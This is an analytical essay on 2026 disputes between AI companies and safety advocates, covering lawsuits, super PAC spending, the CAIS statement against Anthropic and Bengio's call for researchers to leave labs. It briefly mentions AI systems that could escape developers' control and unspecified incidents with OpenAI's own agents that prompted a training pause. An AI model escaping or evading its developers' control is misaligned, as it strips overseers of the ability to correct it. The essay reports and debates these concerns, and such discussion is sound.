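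OpenAI and Encode could easily have reached a deal if OpenAI wanted only to know whether Musk had funded Encode. Encode could have sworn in writing that it had received no money from him, and OpenAI could have withdrawn its request for messages about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims. But a sworn statement would not have been enough if OpenAI's aim was to discourage criticism, as Calvin suspected. OpenAI's demand for the messages makes his suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, since lawyers often ask for more than they need.

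OpenAI probably lost more goodwill in the dispute than it gained in information. Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is now one of the lawyers suing OpenAI and four other companies to stop frontier development. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, is now asking who backs the critics of safety advocates. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI. He has an obvious interest in the matter, as OpenAI did when it tried to find out whether Musk was backing its critics.

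Knowing who funds a warning does not settle whether it is true. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10 per cent or more. This makes it hard to believe that companies invented the fear to sell products. They could still use a sincere fear to win favourable rules, so advocates and companies would do better to argue about the terms of those rules than about each other's backers.

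### The election of 2026

Two networks of super PACs took opposite sides in the 2026 congressional elections. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts independently of candidates. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wanted light national rules in place of state laws. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, wanted stronger safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic.

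The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of it, or 42 per cent, for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law on AI safety. Bores lost his primary in June. He said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

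The AI funds were then much more cautious. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, failed, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts the AI and cryptocurrency industries' funds together. These funds lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to produce a result, with $74.7 million spent on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. White's follow-up, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), adds that the same funds also backed candidates who were always going to win, so their overall record overstates their influence.

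Public First exaggerated when it called the result "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Democrats won control of Congress, so Republicans did badly regardless of who funded them. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also identifies anger about data centres as an important influence on key races, and a voter who objects to a nearby data centre may have no opinion about safety tests.

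A truce on election spending would have required the two networks to agree at least partly on policy, because Leading the Future probably wanted to warn other politicians against writing AI laws as well as defeat Bores, who had written one. Spending less would have weakened that warning. In theory, two sides that only want to win a seat could both halve their spending without changing the odds, if each side's chance depends on its share of the money. Candidates have managed something similar. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren each agreed to give to charity if an outside group advertised on their behalf, and most outside groups stayed off television.

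### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the election, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, the development of superintelligence, and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control.

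Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the defendants. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Using the companies' own statements is clever litigation, but it could make future cooperation harder. The reports that SB 53 requires are useful only if companies are candid in them, and a company that expects its statements to be used against it in court has a reason to write less.

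Aviation has a partial remedy for this. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which encourages them to keep reporting. AI companies could receive similar protection for honest warnings without becoming immune from claims for harm their models cause.

Other plaintiffs want less than a complete stop. Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states sued OpenAI in October and are seeking an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

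Florida's demand suggests a possible settlement with the four non-profits. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outside evaluators. The five defendants could make that promise legally binding, and in return the plaintiffs could drop their demand for a halt. Each company would gain some assurance that its main rivals had to accept the same scrutiny. The settlement would cover five of the seven labs within about six months of the lead, leaving out only Amazon and Moonshot. But the plaintiffs believe no current method can keep these systems under control, and outside evaluation wouldn't provide one. A plaintiff who holds that view firmly might reject any settlement that let training continue.

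Four of the same five companies also face a lawsuit that consumers filed in September, accusing them of agreeing to slow down. If the companies negotiated a joint limit on development to satisfy the non-profit organisations, the consumers could cite it as further evidence. A limit ordered by a judge could carry less of that risk than a private deal.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that benefit itself, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". CAIS's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories "a rare coalition", and they do come from camps that usually attack each other. They include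 Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Rumman Chowdhury, who works on present harms; the founders of PauseAI; and Guillaume Verdon, who launched effective accelerationism as Beff Jezos.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three more specific charges by CAIS. It said that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Both sides can cite SB 1047 on the last charge, because Anthropic persuaded Wiener to weaken the bill but then gave it cautious support, which OpenAI and Google never did.

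On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). They included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic was trying to get AI companies to compete on safety. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, but its value later fell closer to $1 trillion.

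Anthropic could not have made a deal with the whole coalition, because its members all attacked the company but wanted different things from it. A long pause, for example, would have pleased PauseAI and appalled Verdon. A smaller deal with CAIS alone was more plausible, because two of CAIS's three accusations imply something Anthropic could do. The company could have promised outside review of every risk report and public support for stricter bills in exchange for CAIS dropping the claim that Anthropic's safety brand is misleading. Neither side has said that it made such an offer.

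### Inside the labs or against them?

The statement exposed an old disagreement among people who fear a catastrophe. Some work at the labs or with them, and others think this help makes the danger worse. On 8 October 2026 Bengio, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asked researchers at the frontier companies to leave. His argument has four main premises:

1. No company or country is prepared to build very advanced AI safely.
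2. Safety teams inside the companies do not slow the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.
3. Chief executives answer to shareholders and fear their rivals, so they will not slow down enough by themselves, and governments are not on track to regulate in time.
4. Safer projects outside the companies need time and people. Bengio founded one of them, LawZero, in 2025, and Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October.

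Bengio admits that he once ignored warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He does not condemn people who stay, and he concedes that they have far more information and resources than outsiders.

People who work with the labs assume powerful AI is coming whether or not they help, so they focus on how carefully the leading companies build it, which depends partly on who works there. Holden Karnofsky believes an internal policy made Anthropic build its safeguards against biological weapons, which gives this view some support. Staff can also examine a model months before the public sees it. If the most worried people leave, less worried people may take their jobs.

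Some critics of Anthropic dispute the claim that AI is coming anyway. They argue that starting a safety-minded competitor sped up the race, and that no later safety work could make up for it. This is hard to test, because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. Labs now struggle to keep a six-month lead, which suggests that others would have built similar models before long, though even a year's delay could matter.

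The claim about replacements supports Bengio more than it seems to. If a lab replaces a safety researcher with someone 70 per cent as effective, it loses 30 per cent of one person's safety work, while an outside project gains all of the original researcher's work. But because the lab loses so little, the departure puts little pressure on it. Bengio's call therefore makes most sense for people who make models more capable, since their departure would slow the race. For safety researchers, the case for leaving depends on whether they can do useful work elsewhere.

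People who leave an AI lab can go to LawZero, but it is small. Its $200 million is about what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in two days of the third quarter of 2026. Bengio plans to raise billions more, and he believes his design, a system that predicts honestly instead of pursuing goals, need not cost more than current ones. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a podcast episode recorded before his October letter, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as reliable in practice as he hopes and fear it could arrive too late to matter. If the critics are right, the fourth premise fails for LawZero, but people who leave a lab have other places to go.

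In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that he was moving to METR, an outside evaluator. Like Bengio, he thinks competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Unlike LawZero, METR needs the companies' cooperation, because an evaluator learns little about a private model unless its developer provides access. If advocates and labs stopped dealing with each other, jobs like Benton's would be among the first to lose their value.

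This dispute stems from a disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. That person should want the most careful lab to employ more careful people. Someone who thinks the problems are far too hard for those methods has little reason to prefer one lab to another, and good reason to want all of them to stop. Neither will persuade the other by pointing to Anthropic's behaviour, because they mostly disagree about whether good behaviour would be enough.

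People who leave and people who stay can also help each other. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that members of a declining organisation can leave or speak up, and that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave. When Coxon resigned, important staff members who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Their support made it harder to dismiss him as one unhappy employee, and his resignation gave their complaint more weight. If they had all left at once, they could no longer have argued their case inside the company.

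### Do radicals help moderates?

Advocates who negotiate with companies often worry that angrier allies will discredit them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, using two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's aims and tactics but kept the description of the moderate group the same.

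Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property. By comparison, the moderates seemed less radical, so people identified with them more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

The radicals themselves, however, tend to lose support. In six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. Both results can hold if the public punishes a group for its own tactics but views its more moderate allies more favorably because they differ from it.

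A British study by Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose slightly, from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news, so something else that week could have contributed.

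Violence can also do far more damage than these studies suggest, because the experiments measured people's opinions of moderate groups but not how they voted. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) estimated that violent protests in the United States in 1968 moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

None of this research is about AI, and it is less encouraging for AI advocates than it may seem. The lawsuit, the protest outside Anthropic and the MisAnthropic Statement combine radical demands with lawful, fairly ordinary tactics. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics, but not radical aims, made moderates look better, so these campaigns may do little to make moderates more popular, though they probably don't hurt them much either. Breaking the law might create a stronger contrast with moderates, but doing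 so for a few points of support would be reckless.

A lab's managers may also react differently from the public. They already know how METR differs from PauseAI, so they don't need a radical group to make METR look reasonable. They might still prefer a deal with METR if refusing one meant facing PauseAI, a lawsuit or a stricter law, but that would have more to do with bargaining power than with how reasonable METR looks.

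### When pressure works

Conflict can produce cooperation by making refusal worse for a company than agreement. Suppose an outside audit would do a company 3 units of harm, in money and embarrassment, and 1 unit of good, so the company will refuse it. If refusing would lead to lawsuits, resignations and bad publicity that do 4 units of harm, the company does better to accept. On this view, advocates who offer only friendly advice will get only the measures that companies already want.

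Public pressure has helped departing employees. In May 2024 OpenAI released former staff from agreements not to criticise it, after journalists exposed the agreements. Anthropic had similar clauses and dropped them only after the public criticism of OpenAI, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post by a harsh critic of Anthropic. Both firms gave up little, but the change allowed people like Coxon and Benton to explain in public why they had left.

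The events of September 2026 are more important and harder to interpret. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators three days after Coxon's resignation became public, and Altman's matching promise and the White House accord followed within the month. This order fits the theory that anger produces concessions, but pressure may have affected the timing and boldness of the promise more than its substance. The labs had begun discussing a standards body before the resignation, and Amodei is very unlikely to have formed his views on pacing in three days.

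OpenAI's training pause shows how such timelines can mislead. Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, reports that OpenAI paused training the week before Florida asked a judge to restrict its new models. A spokesperson announced the pause after that request, which made it look like a response to the lawsuit. The lawsuit, which began in June, might still have contributed, but a series of incidents with OpenAI's own agents gave the company a more direct reason to stop.

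SB 53 is better evidence that pressure matters. OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought the stronger bill, and disclosure became law only after a two-year campaign. Even then, the companies accepted requirements that were easy to meet, and advocates failed to get audits. Cooperation that required no pressure, such as exchanging jailbreaks, immediately benefited each lab. Pressure therefore seems most useful for measures that burden a company but do not threaten its position in the race.

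Pressure also has to stop when a company gives in. If it continues, the company pays 3 for the audit and still suffers the bad publicity, so it would have done better to refuse. Animal welfare groups opposing caged eggs usually ended a campaign against a company once it promised to change, which gave the next company a reason to promise too.

Safety advocates find it harder to make that offer. Anthropic supported SB 53, funded Public First and invited in evaluators, yet in November CAIS's coalition singled out Anthropic alone. The signatories explained that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, presents itself as a safety company. Another lab could easily conclude that it is safer to promise nothing. CAIS could reassure that lab by stating its terms and keeping to them, but it can't speak for PauseAI, four non-profit plaintiffs or eight states. A company that wants peace with its critics has the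 same problem as a lab that wants a pause with its rivals, because any one of them can carry on after the others agree to stop.
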